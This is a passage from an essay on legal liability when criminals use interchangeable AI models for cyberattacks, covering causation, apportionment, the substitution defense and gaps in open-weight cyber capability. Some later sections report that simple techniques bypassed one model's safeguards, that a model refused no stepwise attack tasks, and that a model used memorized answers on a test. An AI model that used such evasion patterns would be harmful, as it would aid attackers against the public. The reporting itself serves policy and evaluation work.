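| Test by Modarres and colleagues | Correct identifications | Errors |
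|---|---|---|
| Eight models, unaltered text | 81% | 19% |
| Eight models, after paraphrasing and removal of formatting and punctuation | 56% | 44% |
| Pairs of Llama models (guessing gives 50%) | 61–72% | 28–39% |
| Three pairs of an original model and its distilled copy (guessing gives 50%) | 75%, 78% and 99.6% | 25%, 22% and 0.4% |

The classifier did even worse on short texts, and was right 22% to 27% of the time when given 50 words of disguised text. It also did poorly when the task left a model little freedom, with 36% accuracy on rewriting tasks even though the model's output was unaltered. Attack code might be hard to classify for the same reason, since the target system limits what the code can look like, but the study didn't test code.

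Investigators can do better if they can still send questions to the suspected model. Earlier research cited by *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identified 42 model versions with eight designed questions, and *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* puts the accuracy at over 95%. *One Token Is Enough* looks for a model's identity in the pattern of its answers to ordinary prompts. These methods could expose a dishonest reseller, but they don't work on files that criminals left behind. For text alone, the survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) reports results that are strong for families of models but sensitive to the prompt and the generation settings, and investigators may not know either one.

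A civil court needs only a probability above 50%, so even 56% accuracy might seem sufficient. That is true if the eight models were equally likely suspects and the criminals certainly used one of them. If there is a 20% chance that they used a ninth model, the probability that the classifier has named the right one falls to

0.80 × 0.56 = 0.448, or about 45%,

and the victims lose. Modarres and colleagues acknowledge that their tests assume a known list of candidates, and they warn against using the method alone for decisions about individuals.

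How often criminals use each model matters too. Suppose Acme's model is behind 90% of such attacks and Zenith's behind 10%, and a classifier is right 81% of the time about either. When it names Zenith, the chance that it is correct is

(0.10 × 0.81) / (0.10 × 0.81 + 0.90 × 0.19) = 0.081 / 0.252, or about 32%.

A court that looked only at the 81% would hold Zenith liable on evidence that is probably wrong.

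### Dividing a billion dollars by market share

Suppose criminals cause a blackout, causing $1 billion in losses, with a model from one of three careless developers, but nobody can find out which developer. Acme has 60% of the market, Zenith 30%, and a third company 10%. By market share, they owe $600 million, $300 million and $100 million. If the third company is bankrupt, the victims lose its $100 million under the New York rule. Under the rule in *Summers*, they could collect the entire $1 billion from Zenith, which could then try to recover $700 million from the others.

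It is hard to decide what to count when measuring each developer's market share. In *Sindell*, the relevant market was DES sold to prevent miscarriages, because that was the dangerous use. The equivalent here would be the use of models for hacking, which developers may not measure and criminals try to hide. Total revenue would include much harmless work, such as payroll, and a free open-weight model has downloads but perhaps no revenue.

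A court could adjust the shares for safety, in the spirit of Rostron's proposal. If Acme's safeguard would stop 70% of attackers and the other two companies have none, Acme's 60 points of market share shrink to 18. The total is then 18 + 30 + 10 = 58, so Acme owes about $310 million, Zenith $517 million and the third company $172 million. Acme owes much less than Zenith despite having twice as many customers. The court would need evidence of how well the safeguard works, in addition to sales figures.

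### Dividing it by what each model adds

Market shares don't measure how much a model increases the danger. The Shapley value does, by averaging what each model adds over every order in which the models could have arrived. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide what a group achieves together among its members. For *n* developers, the share of developer *i* is

(1/*n*!) × the sum, over all *n*! orders, of [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

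where *S* is the set of models that arrived before *i*'s, and *v* is the attackers' chance of success with the models in that set.

If we leave out the older model N, the group's chance in the running example is 2% with no covered model, 19% with Zenith's alone, and 20% with Acme's, whether or not Zenith's is also available. The two developers can arrive in two orders, with either Acme or Zenith first.

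| Order of arrival | Points added by Acme | Points added by Zenith |
|---|---|---|
| Acme, then Zenith | 20 − 2 = 18 | 20 − 20 = 0 |
| Zenith, then Acme | 20 − 19 = 1 | 19 − 2 = 17 |
| Average | 9.5 | 8.5 |

The averages add up to the actual rise of 18 points. They stay the same whichever company really released first, so neither can reduce its share by waiting for the other. On the marginal view, by contrast, the first company to release bore nearly all the responsibility.

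Converting points into dollars means allowing for the 2% chance that the group had without either model. Of a $1 billion loss, Acme would owe 9.5/20, or $475 million, and Zenith 8.5/20, or $425 million. The remaining $100 million is the harm expected without either model. The judges in *Hamilton* suggested a similar deduction, because the trial court had estimated that careless marketing accounted for 33% of the risk but calculated damages as if it accounted for all of the risk.

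A supporter of the marginal view would object that Zenith shouldn't pay $425 million if its release came second and made nothing worse. A supporter of the contribution view would object that, if the criminals are known to have used Zenith's model, Acme would be paying $475 million for an attack in which its model played no part. Both objections are serious, and the second seems decisive in an ordinary lawsuit over one attack. Dividing the liability this way makes more sense for setting contributions to a fund in advance, when nobody knows whose model criminals will use.

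The result also depends on who is included. If N is a third participant, there are six possible orders. N adds two points in the two orders where it comes first and nothing in the other four, so its average is two-thirds of a point. Its developer would owe about $33 million for a model that nobody considers unsafe. To avoid this, a court would have to include only developers that were at fault, so it would still have to decide which models were safe to release.

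The Shapley value is better than market shares at dividing liability when models are used together. Suppose the group has a 2% chance of success with neither model or only one, but a 20% chance with both. Whichever model is added second contributes all 18 percentage points. Averaged over the two possible orders, each developer's contribution is nine points, regardless of sales.

Using the Shapley value would take much more testing. For ten developers, market shares require ten sales figures, while the Shapley value could require attackers' chance of success with each of the 1,024 (2¹⁰) possible combinations of models. If attackers always use the single best model available, it requires only their chance of success with each of the ten models and with none. Even those figures would be hard to estimate for a catastrophe that has rarely or never happened.

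### Strict liability and the European directive

Under strict liability, as in the Future of Life Institute's draft bill, victims would not have to argue about fault, but they would still have to argue about causation. A company that blasts rock with dynamite may have to pay for damage even if it was careful, but a neighbor still has to show that the blast cracked the wall. Strict liability could also make more developers share a loss, because a developer could no longer avoid its share by proving that it had released its model carefully.

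The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will soon give claimants more help with causation. It covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software, including AI, as a product. Claimants must prove a defect, damage, and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. Courts must presume the link if the claimant shows that the product was defective and that the damage is of a kind typical of that defect. They can also presume it if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the link is likely. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, which might include its logs, and presume a defect if the company refuses.

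Zenith could try to rebut the presumption of causation. The Directive doesn't define causation, so a national court might still accept the argument about Acme's model. Victims would also have to show that a model is defective because it helps criminals, and it's far from certain that they could. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, lost data, or damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work. A factory that lost a week's production in the blackout would have to rely on other law.

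### Insurance, punitive damages and their critics

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), argues for strict liability backed by compulsory insurance and punitive damages. Weil reasons that some catastrophes would cost more than any developer or insurer could pay, so the threat of a lawsuit wouldn't deter developers enough. Weil would therefore add punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals that a developer ran such a risk.

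Suppose a cyberattack causes $50 million of damage, and for every hundred such attacks we expect one catastrophe that causes $100 billion of damage, which nobody could pay for. The unpaid risk is $1 billion per attack, so a court would add $1 billion in punitive damages to the $50 million. This gives developers a much stronger incentive, but only if the victims of the smaller attack can win. If Zenith escapes liability because of Acme's model, the court has no award to which it can add punitive damages.

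Insurance could avoid this problem if the whole industry paid into one fund. The United States has something similar for nuclear power. When an accident costs more than a reactor operator's own insurance covers, the operators of other reactors contribute too, even though their reactors weren't involved. Cristian Trout draws on that history in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) and recommends strict but limited liability for AI developers, with compulsory insurance.

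With a common fund, blackout victims would have to show that the criminals needed an AI model, but not whose. Acme and Zenith couldn't defeat the claim by pointing to each other, since both would already have paid. The fund would still need a fair way to set contributions. If every developer paid the same, careful companies would subsidize careless ones, and a safeguard that cut the risk by 70% would save its developer almost nothing. Insurers could charge less for safer models, but they have little experience with AI catastrophes to base their prices on.

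Critics of liability doubt that it should have such a large role. Ramakrishnan's argument that lawsuits after the fact are inadequate by themselves also applies to shared liability, since a company that expects to be bankrupt after a catastrophe has little reason to care what share of the damages it would owe. Dean Ball, who opposed SB 1047, proposed in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that government-approved private bodies certify developers that meet their safety standards. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. If Acme and Zenith were both certified, the blackout's victims would probably recover nothing from either, even if the criminals could not have succeeded without one of their models.

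## Whether it matters that someone else would have supplied the same thing

Much of the disagreement so far comes down to one excuse, which is far older than AI. A supplier whose product has helped to cause harm replies that if it hadn't supplied the product, someone else would have. This is the substitution defense, and it combines two claims:

- Without this supplier, the harm would have been just as large, because somebody else would have supplied an equivalent.
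- A supplier isn't answerable for harm that would have been just as large without it.

Zenith's defense depends on both a factual claim about the size of the harm, which evidence can refute, and a moral or legal claim about who is answerable for it, which evidence about criminals' habits cannot settle. People who reject the defense often attack both claims at once, which makes it hard to tell what they would say if the facts went against them.

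The but-for test rests on the legal claim that it matters whether someone else would have supplied the same thing, so a court that uses the test has only the facts left to decide. Supporters of the marginal view also accept this claim. Those who think contribution is enough reject it, and under Mowshowitz's safe-model baseline it holds only when the substitute is safe.

### Glover's bandits

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, the philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) observed that most people don't take the excuse "if I don't do it, someone else will" very seriously, but that anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences will find it very hard to answer. If the consequences are the same whether or not Zenith releases its model, such a person seems to have no reason to object to the release.

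Some of these excuses confuse a tiny difference with no difference. Glover imagined a hundred bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a hundred beans. In the first raid, each bandit steals a whole plate. A week later, each takes one bean from every plate. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm" (quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting*, 2013), even though the villagers are as hungry as they were the week before.

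Glover answered with a principle of divisibility, under which a harm too small to notice still counts as a fraction of a noticeable one. A bandit who takes one bean from each of a hundred plates has stolen a full lunch. The principle rebuts a developer's claim that its contribution is negligible. If Acme adds one percentage point to the chance of causing a $600 million blackout, and there are ten attempts a year, the expected added harm is $60 million a year.

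Glover's argument about the bandits doesn't cover real substitution. If one bandit stays at home and a willing replacement takes his place, the villagers lose the same number of beans. Glover had less to offer on this case. According to Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of course notes, one suggestion was to keep the "no difference" argument secret, because people would use bad versions of it to excuse terrible behavior. That may be sensible advice for a philosopher, but legislators can't follow it because they have to publish their laws.

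Someone who cares only about consequences can still object to most real cases, because the substitute is rarely certain. Kagan (2011) describes the hard cases as those where many people together make things worse, yet it seems to make no difference what any one of them does. Zenith's case isn't quite that hard. On the earlier figures, there was a 28% chance that a blackout would not have happened without its model, so each $600 million blackout includes an expected

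0.28 × $600 million = $168 million

of extra damage.

A different reply to Glover appeals to fairness. Glover contrasted a person who stops helping to push a car, which makes the others push harder, with a person who doesn't vote, which burdens nobody. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) argues that not doing your part can be unfair even when nobody has to do more as a result. This reply is persuasive if Acme has paid for a safeguard and Zenith hasn't. But each company uses the other as its excuse when neither has a safeguard, and the reply is much less persuasive then because there is no shared effort for Zenith to shirk.

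### Parfit's torturers

Derek Parfit thought it was a mistake to look at one act at a time. In one of his examples, which the New Statesman explains, each of a thousand torturers presses a button that very slightly increases the pain of each of a thousand victims. No torturer makes any victim's pain perceptibly worse, but the victims end up in agony. Parfit concluded that "we must appeal to what the torturers together do".

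Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if the harm would have happened without it. This argument applies to substitutes such as Acme's and Zenith's models. Their releases form such a set because the criminals needed at least one of the models. Judging the releases together is the moral counterpart of applying the but-for test to both companies at once.

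Parfit also denied that each member of a group is responsible for a fixed share of the total. So even if both companies acted wrongly, the argument doesn't settle how to divide the damages.

Critics have challenged the inference from what a group does to what its members do wrong. *Overdetermination and Obligation* argues that the wrongness of an act doesn't depend directly on what the group's acts bring about, and that in these cases it depends on the intentions of the people involved. This account works well for torturers but badly for careless companies like Acme and Zenith, since neither intended anyone to lose power.

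Petersson (2018) makes what seems the stronger reply. It begins with a joke about a paper rejected by the *Journal of Over-Determination*, which turns down any paper that either of its two reviewers dislikes. Both disliked this one, so neither reviewer's verdict made a difference. Petersson would keep the simple account of harm, on which an act harms somebody only if they would have been better off without it, and argues that this has less radical consequences for wrongness and responsibility than people fear. One could then say that Zenith acted wrongly by taking an unjustified risk, even though its model left nobody worse off. A regulator could fine Zenith on that basis, but victims would have more trouble getting compensation, which is normally for harm.

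### Coal and oil in court

Judges have considered the substitution defense most often in disputes about fossil fuels. Envlaw's *Gloucester Resources case* calls it the "Drug Dealers Defence" and lists Australian coal disputes going back to 2005 in which courts or the national government accepted some version of it.

In February 2019, the NSW Land and Environment Court (2019) rejected the argument that someone else would have supplied the same thing. Gloucester Resources had sought approval for an open-cut coal mine in New South Wales. The mine and its coal would have produced at least 37.8 million tonnes of greenhouse gases. The company argued that without the mine, investors would open others in countries such as India and Indonesia, and steelmakers would burn that coal instead.

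Brian Preston, the chief judge, mostly attacked the factual claim that mines in other countries would replace the company's own. The company had no evidence about prices or supply to support it, and other countries might follow Australia's lead and refuse such mines. Preston cited *WildEarth Guardians v. US Bureau of Land Management*, a 2017 case in which American judges ruled against an agency that had assumed other coal would perfectly replace any coal it declined to lease. The judges called the assumption irrational because it contradicted basic principles of supply and demand.

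Preston also gave a reason that depends less on the evidence. An unacceptable environmental impact "remains unacceptable regardless of where it is caused", so the chance that somebody else would cause it is no reason to approve it. But Preston was discussing a "hypothetical and uncertain" alternative, and it's unclear how far the reasoning applies to one that is certain, such as Acme's model, which is already on the market.

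Preston found that other Australian mines, existing or approved, could supply steelmakers with similar coal. This answered the worry that mining would move to countries with looser rules, but it also suggests that steelmakers would have burned roughly as much coal without the new mine, as the company argued. The ruling didn't depend on resolving this, because the mine's planning, visual and social effects were enough reason to refuse it, and its emissions were only a further reason.

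In Britain, the dispute was about what a council had to know before approving oil wells in Surrey. The developer's environmental assessment covered emissions at the site but not those from burning the oil. Leggatt (2024), in *R (on the application of Sarah Finch) v Surrey County Council*, held for the majority of the UK Supreme Court that burning the oil was an effect of extracting it, since somebody would inevitably burn it. Cornerstone Barristers' *Finch vs Surrey County Council judgment handed down* explains that extraction met the but-for test because the oil would otherwise have stayed in the ground.

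The test was easy to satisfy because it concerned *this* oil, just as a detailed enough description of the blackout makes Zenith's model a but-for cause. Leggatt treated replacement as a separate question of fact. He cited UN research that each barrel left undeveloped in one region reduces world consumption by 0.2 to 0.6 barrels in the long run, which means other producers replace 40% to 80% of the oil. In the earlier example, the share of attackers who would have succeeded with Acme's model, 72%, is within that range.

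That September, a High Court judge applied the ruling to a proposed coal mine at Whitehaven in northern England. The mining company said its coal would replace American coal, so total emissions wouldn't rise. Holgate (2024), in *FoE v SoS Levelling Up, Housing & Communities*, answered that the company had treated two chains of cause and effect as one. In the first, miners dig up the coal and steelmakers burn it, while in the second, Whitehaven's lower price leads an American mine to dig up less. A reduction in American emissions might offset the emissions from Whitehaven's coal, but the latter would still be an effect of the mine. If the company were right, nobody would have to assess either the burning or the replacement, which Holgate called absurd.

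The company also needed evidence that nearly all of its coal would replace American coal. By its own later figures, emissions would rise unless at least 91.5% of its coal did so, and an expert at the public inquiry put the threshold at 99%. But the company's own consultants expected Asian demand for that kind of American coal to grow, so the American mines might have sold the displaced coal elsewhere.

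Holgate's distinction would fit the blackout. The criminals' use of Zenith's model led to the damage, and any attack they would otherwise have made with Acme's model is a possible offset, which Zenith would have to prove. But both British cases concerned the information officials need before they approve a project, not who pays for harm. Officials who have that information may still approve the project.

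An AI company can also meet extra demand more easily than a coal or oil producer can, which helps Zenith. Replacing a barrel of oil means pumping another one, usually at a higher cost, so prices rise and people burn a little less. If criminals move from Zenith's model to Acme's, Acme needs only some extra computing power to serve them, and none if they can download the model. The American judges thought it irrational to assume perfect substitution for coal, but that assumption could be realistic for AI if the models are similar enough.

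### The Shell case

The defense did better in the Netherlands. Milieudefensie, an environmental group, asked for an order that Shell cut its emissions by 45% between 2019 and 2030, including those from the fuel its customers burn. In *Shell Plc c Milieudefensie* (2024), The Hague Court of Appeal accepted that Shell has a duty to help limit climate change and that fossil fuel producers share responsibility for limiting supply, but it refused the order.

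The Hague Court of Appeal could find no agreed percentage by which an individual company should cut its emissions. Shell might increase its customers' emissions while reducing the world's, by selling gas to a factory that used to burn coal. According to Lexxion's *Climate Litigation Brief #4/2024* (2024), the court also considered an order to cut customers' emissions ineffective, because other companies could take over Shell's business of buying and reselling oil and gas.

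The court's use of substitution was narrow. The judges found that Shell had a duty, and used substitution only to reject a particular order. If Shell stops reselling another producer's oil, that oil is still for sale, whereas oil that Shell never extracts is not. The closest AI equivalent to Shell as a reseller would be a company that hosts someone else's open-weight model, rather than the developer that trained it.

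The same court had been less receptive in 2018, when the Dutch government argued that the country's emissions were too small to matter and that other states had to act too. The judges replied, in a passage Preston later quoted, that every state could then excuse itself by pointing to the others, "a consequence that cannot be accepted".

The Shell case was before the Dutch Supreme Court in October 2026 (Donovan 2026, *Big Oil on Trial*). On June 25, a Paris court ruled that TotalEnergies must account for the emissions from the oil and gas its customers burn (Sarliève 2026, *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?*). On November 13, the Norwegian Supreme Court invalidated production approvals for three oilfields. *Two-And-A-Half Steps Forward and Two Steps Back* (Green 2026) finds both advances and setbacks in what that judgment requires of environmental assessments. A duty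 to count emissions makes them harder to ignore, but a company can comply and still argue that someone else would have sold the fuel.

### Export rules that accept the defense

US export control rules include the substitution defense under the name "foreign availability". Under its regulations, the Commerce Department assesses whether buyers in a restricted country can actually get an item of comparable quality from a non-American source, in large enough quantities to make the American control ineffective. If they can, the department can lift the control. Under the Export Administration Act of 1979, the president could keep a control in place for national security reasons, but then had to negotiate with the other supplier countries to end the availability.

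The reasoning seems sound when the only aim is to keep something from an adversary, since a control that fails to do this only costs American companies sales. But the substitute has to be foreign. If Acme and Zenith are both American, neither can cite the other's product as a substitute, because the government can restrict both.

The department used similar reasoning for AI in its January 2025 *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The rule would have required a license to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. It did not restrict open-weight models, and it exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, an exemption much like the one in the EU code's rule on theft. The department announced in May that it was rescinding the rule, shortly before companies would have had to comply with most of it.

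Under that rule, two closed models like Acme's and Zenith's couldn't have exempted each other. A single open-weight release, even a reckless one, could have exempted every weaker closed model. That is reasonable for a rule about secrecy, but it would be a strange way to decide who compensates the victims of a blackout, since one company's recklessness would cancel the obligations of all the others.

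### What a $10 million safeguard is worth

The choice of rule also affects what companies do beforehand. Suppose Acme and Zenith each face a 5% chance every year that criminals will use their model to cause a $600 million blackout, which is an expected loss of $30 million for each model. A safeguard costs each company $10 million a year and stops 70% of attackers. Of those it stops, 72% succeed with the other company's model if that has no safeguard. A company that has installed the safeguard has been careful and owes nothing. (All of these figures are invented.)

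If only Acme installs it, the expected damage from attacks with Zenith's model rises to

$30 million + (0.70 × 0.72 × $30 million) = about $45 million,

because some of Acme's attackers move to Zenith. Zenith's expected costs under two rules are then:

| Who has the safeguard | Zenith's cost if a rival's carelessness is a full defense | Zenith's cost if it is liable whenever criminals use its model |
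|---|---|---|
| Neither company | $0 | $30 million |
| Only Zenith | $10 million | $10 million |
| Only Acme | $45 million | $45 million |
| Both companies | $10 million | $10 million |

If a rival's carelessness is a full defense, Zenith and Acme each lose $10 million by installing the safeguard alone. If each company is instead liable for any blackout caused with its own model, the safeguard saves it at least $20 million, whatever the other company does.

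Companies may still be careful under the defense. If Zenith thinks there is more than about a 22% chance that Acme will install the safeguard, it should install one too, because 22% of $45 million is roughly $10 million. Two companies that trusted each other to be careful would both be careful under either rule. But each would save money if both stayed careless, so the defense gives them no reason to build that trust.

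The better result under the other rule depends on several assumptions. Victims must be able to prove whose model the criminals used. While Acme has no safeguard, Zenith must expect at least a one-in-three chance of having to pay, or a $10 million safeguard isn't worth buying. Zenith must also be able to afford $600 million. Judges must treat the missing safeguard as careless even if the whole industry lacks it, and must not excuse Zenith because the criminals acted freely. The safeguard has to stay in place, which is doubtful for open-weight models, and it can't drive away more than $20 million of legitimate business. Strict liability would weaken the incentive slightly, because Zenith would still owe $9 million for the attackers who got past its safeguard, but its total would be $19 million with the safeguard instead of $30 million without it.

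The marginal view's objection to a lone safeguard still applies. On these figures, one company's safeguard reduces the total expected damage of $60 million a year by only about $6 million, which is less than the safeguard costs. If both companies stop the same attackers, their safeguards together prevent $42 million in damage at a cost of $20 million.

A third company might offer an equivalent model with no safeguard, in a country whose courts and regulators won't act. Attackers whom Acme and Zenith both stop could then go there, and 72% of them would still succeed. The two safeguards would still cost $20 million but prevent only about $12 million of damage. The substitution defense is strongest here, because making Acme and Zenith pay doesn't change what the third company offers.

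## How interchangeable AI models are, and for how long

Mowshowitz assumes that Acme's and Zenith's models are equivalent. In a real lawsuit, the two sides would argue about whether they were, because the but-for defense needs a substitute that criminals could have used at the time of the attack. A rival model released a year later, while the case is waiting for trial, would not support Zenith's defense.

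### What a substitute has to match

Suppose criminals used Zenith's model, and Zenith says they would otherwise have used Acme's. Five things have to be true of Acme's model:

- it could do the particular task the criminals needed;
- its safeguards would not have stopped them;
- they could have got access to it;
- they could have afforded it;
- they could have switched to it in time.

Small doubts about each of the five claims add up. If each has a 90% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are, the chance that all five are true is 0.90⁵, or about 59%. At 85% each, it is 44%, and Zenith loses. Other rivals help Zenith, because only one of them has to qualify.

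Price can matter for crimes that depend on volume, though it hardly matters to a group planning a $600 million blackout. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the cost of cybersecurity tasks that both models in a pair could solve reliably. A task cost $12.50 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. At those prices, ten thousand attempts would cost $125,000 with Claude and $2,800 with DeepSeek, so a fraud gang that used DeepSeek might not have been willing to pay for Claude.

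Some models are capable enough to substitute for another but too hard for criminals to access. A company's unreleased model is no substitute unless criminals can steal it. OpenAI and Anthropic require organizations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting security flaws, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains. Open-weight models have no such requirement, but the largest are hard to run. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, puts its Kimi K3.1 Pro in the 3-trillion-parameter class. A model that size needs about 3 terabytes of memory at one byte per parameter, far more than an ordinary computer has. Many criminals would have to rent the hardware or use a hosting company, which might turn them away.

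### How far the best open models trail

Closed models from different companies can be very close in capability. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in October Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied at 169 points on the general capability index of Epoch AI, a research group. The models also tied at 171 on its cybersecurity index, although some of those scores come from only a few tests. It is therefore easy to imagine real counterparts to Acme and Zenith, at least before considering safeguards.

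Open-weight models matter more to the defense, because a developer can't cut off people who have downloaded them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the first time a publicly available closed model scored at least as high as each major open-weight model and the day that open model's weights became public. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model by this measure, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 no open model had beaten it, so the gap had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

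The two figures for Kimi have different uses in a lawsuit. Criminals had to wait 64 days for an open model as good as Claude Fable 5.1, the closed model that Kimi matched. On this index, the capabilities that closed models first reached in the last 93 days still have no open substitute.

The gap is longer in cybersecurity, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. On Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, the best open-weight model in October was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). But Z.ai had published the weights around the end of August, when the gap was closer to five months.

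Two government bodies have measured the gap with their own tests. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared an earlier Z.ai model with closed models released before it. AISI tested the same model on short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and on long simulated attacks.

| Who measured | What they measured | Open-weight model | Approximate gap when its weights came out |
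|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months |
| CAISI | General ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Short cybersecurity tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 5 months |

These figures don't show that open models are consistently further behind on hacking than on other tasks. CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2. AISI's longer gap on simulated attacks is based on only a few simulations, which don't show whether the model lacked hacking skill or failed to stay on track during a long task.

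The measured gap also depends on the test questions. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post that used 17 benchmarks, put the gap at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. One possible reason is that developers had trained models on some of the public questions. Zenith's lawyers would presumably prefer to cite the public benchmarks, while the victims' lawyers would prefer the private ones.

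### What an overall score can hide

An index combines many tests, so it can hide a large gap between models in the one skill that causing a blackout may depend on. On a set of competition mathematics problems, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw in the Chrome browser's software into a working attack, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%. Averaging the two tests gives 60% and 70%, which makes the models look fairly close, even though GPT-5.5 scored nearly twice as high on the test that criminals would care about.

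Even a score on a single test can hide how far behind a model is on the most serious result. Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure when its weights came out. It scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). The test gives credit for partial progress, such as making the program crash, but the most serious result is being able to run any code on the target. The most capable models achieved that on 20 of 41 tasks on average, and Kimi K3 on none (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

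If the blackout required that last step, Kimi K3 would have been a poor substitute despite being only three months behind overall. It might still have succeeded occasionally, though. If the tries were independent, zero successes in 41 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%, and criminals can try more than once. All the tasks also involved the same piece of software, and a model might do better against an old control system at a power station.

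Developers can also deliberately change a single skill. Moonshot said in October that it had reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). But AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, reports that the model did about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5 from June on three new simulated networks. To decide whether Kimi could have replaced another model in a hacking case, a court would need test results like these rather than a general ranking or the developer's description of what it had removed.

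### Similar answers and similar mistakes

Zenith might also offer evidence that AI models closely resemble one another. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has three wrong answers, two models guessing at random among them would agree a third of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

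Models also give similar answers when there is no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the 1,250 answers compared time to a river or, less often, a weaver.

In the earlier example of a group attacking a grid, Acme's excuse was valid between 19% and 95% of the time, depending on how often the two models would succeed in the same attacks. The similarity between models' mistakes is some reason to expect a figure toward the upper end.

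It isn't a very strong reason, though. The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often one succeeds where the other fails. Choosing from a list of answers is also very different from breaking into a network. Two models could write the same metaphor about time while only one of them could write a working attack program. Models that write differently could also cause the same harm. Classifiers can often tell models apart by their writing, as the attempts to identify a model from its output showed, but two very different programs can switch off the same substation.

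Evidence from hacking tests suggests why different models might succeed at the same tasks. Irregular, a company that tests AI models, planted flaws in open-source software and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code the model had memorized contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Irregular had also seen closed models use memorized code. Models trained on the same public code may therefore find the same flaws in it. Memorization would be less useful against a power grid whose control software was never public.

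The direct way to find out whether the two models are interchangeable is to give both the same targets many times and count how often each succeeds where the other does. Ideally the targets would resemble the system the criminals attacked.

### When one model refuses

Two equally capable models aren't interchangeable if one of them reliably refuses to help. The earlier calculation gave a 72% chance that the criminals would have switched to Acme's model and succeeded. If Acme's safeguards would have stopped a fraction *r* of those who would otherwise have succeeded, the chance becomes 0.72 × (1 − *r*). This falls below 50% once *r* is more than about 31%, so Zenith's excuse fails even if Acme's safeguards would have missed two-thirds of them.

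Recent tests found large differences between models' safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks didn't succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but Irregular's results also suggest that GLM-5.3's safeguards are weak. The model refused none of the 13 hacking scenarios Irregular gave it and completed three.

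Whether a model refuses a request can depend as much on how the request is worded as on what it asks for. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose but none of ten tasks that involved building an attack step by step. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes a test by the nonprofit SaferAI in which the same model refused none of the hacking or biology tasks. A court would have to consider how the criminals in the case would have worded their requests. With an open-weight model, they might not need careful wording, since people who run it themselves can remove its safeguards.

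One model can sometimes substitute for another when the reverse isn't true. Suppose Acme's model runs on its own servers and reliably refuses to help with crimes, while Zenith's is open-weight and doesn't refuse. Zenith can't argue that criminals who used its model could have done the same with Acme's. If a few criminals do get past Acme's safeguards, Acme can still argue that they could have downloaded Zenith's model for free. The but-for test therefore favors the more careful company, which it doesn't do when neither has safeguards.

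Safeguards also complicate comparisons of capability. CAISI tested the closed models with some safeguards switched off to see the most they could do, but the public can't use those versions. So GLM-5.2 may be four months behind the best closed models in skill and still give an attacker more practical help than their public versions do.

### How the date of the attack decides the case

Suppose Acme releases the first model that can black out a power grid, and Zenith releases an equivalent three months later, both without safeguards. If someone uses Acme's model in an attack during those three months, it is clearly a but-for cause of the harm, because the attacker had no substitute. But the first attack may not come until after Zenith's release, when Acme can argue that the attacker could have used Zenith's model instead.

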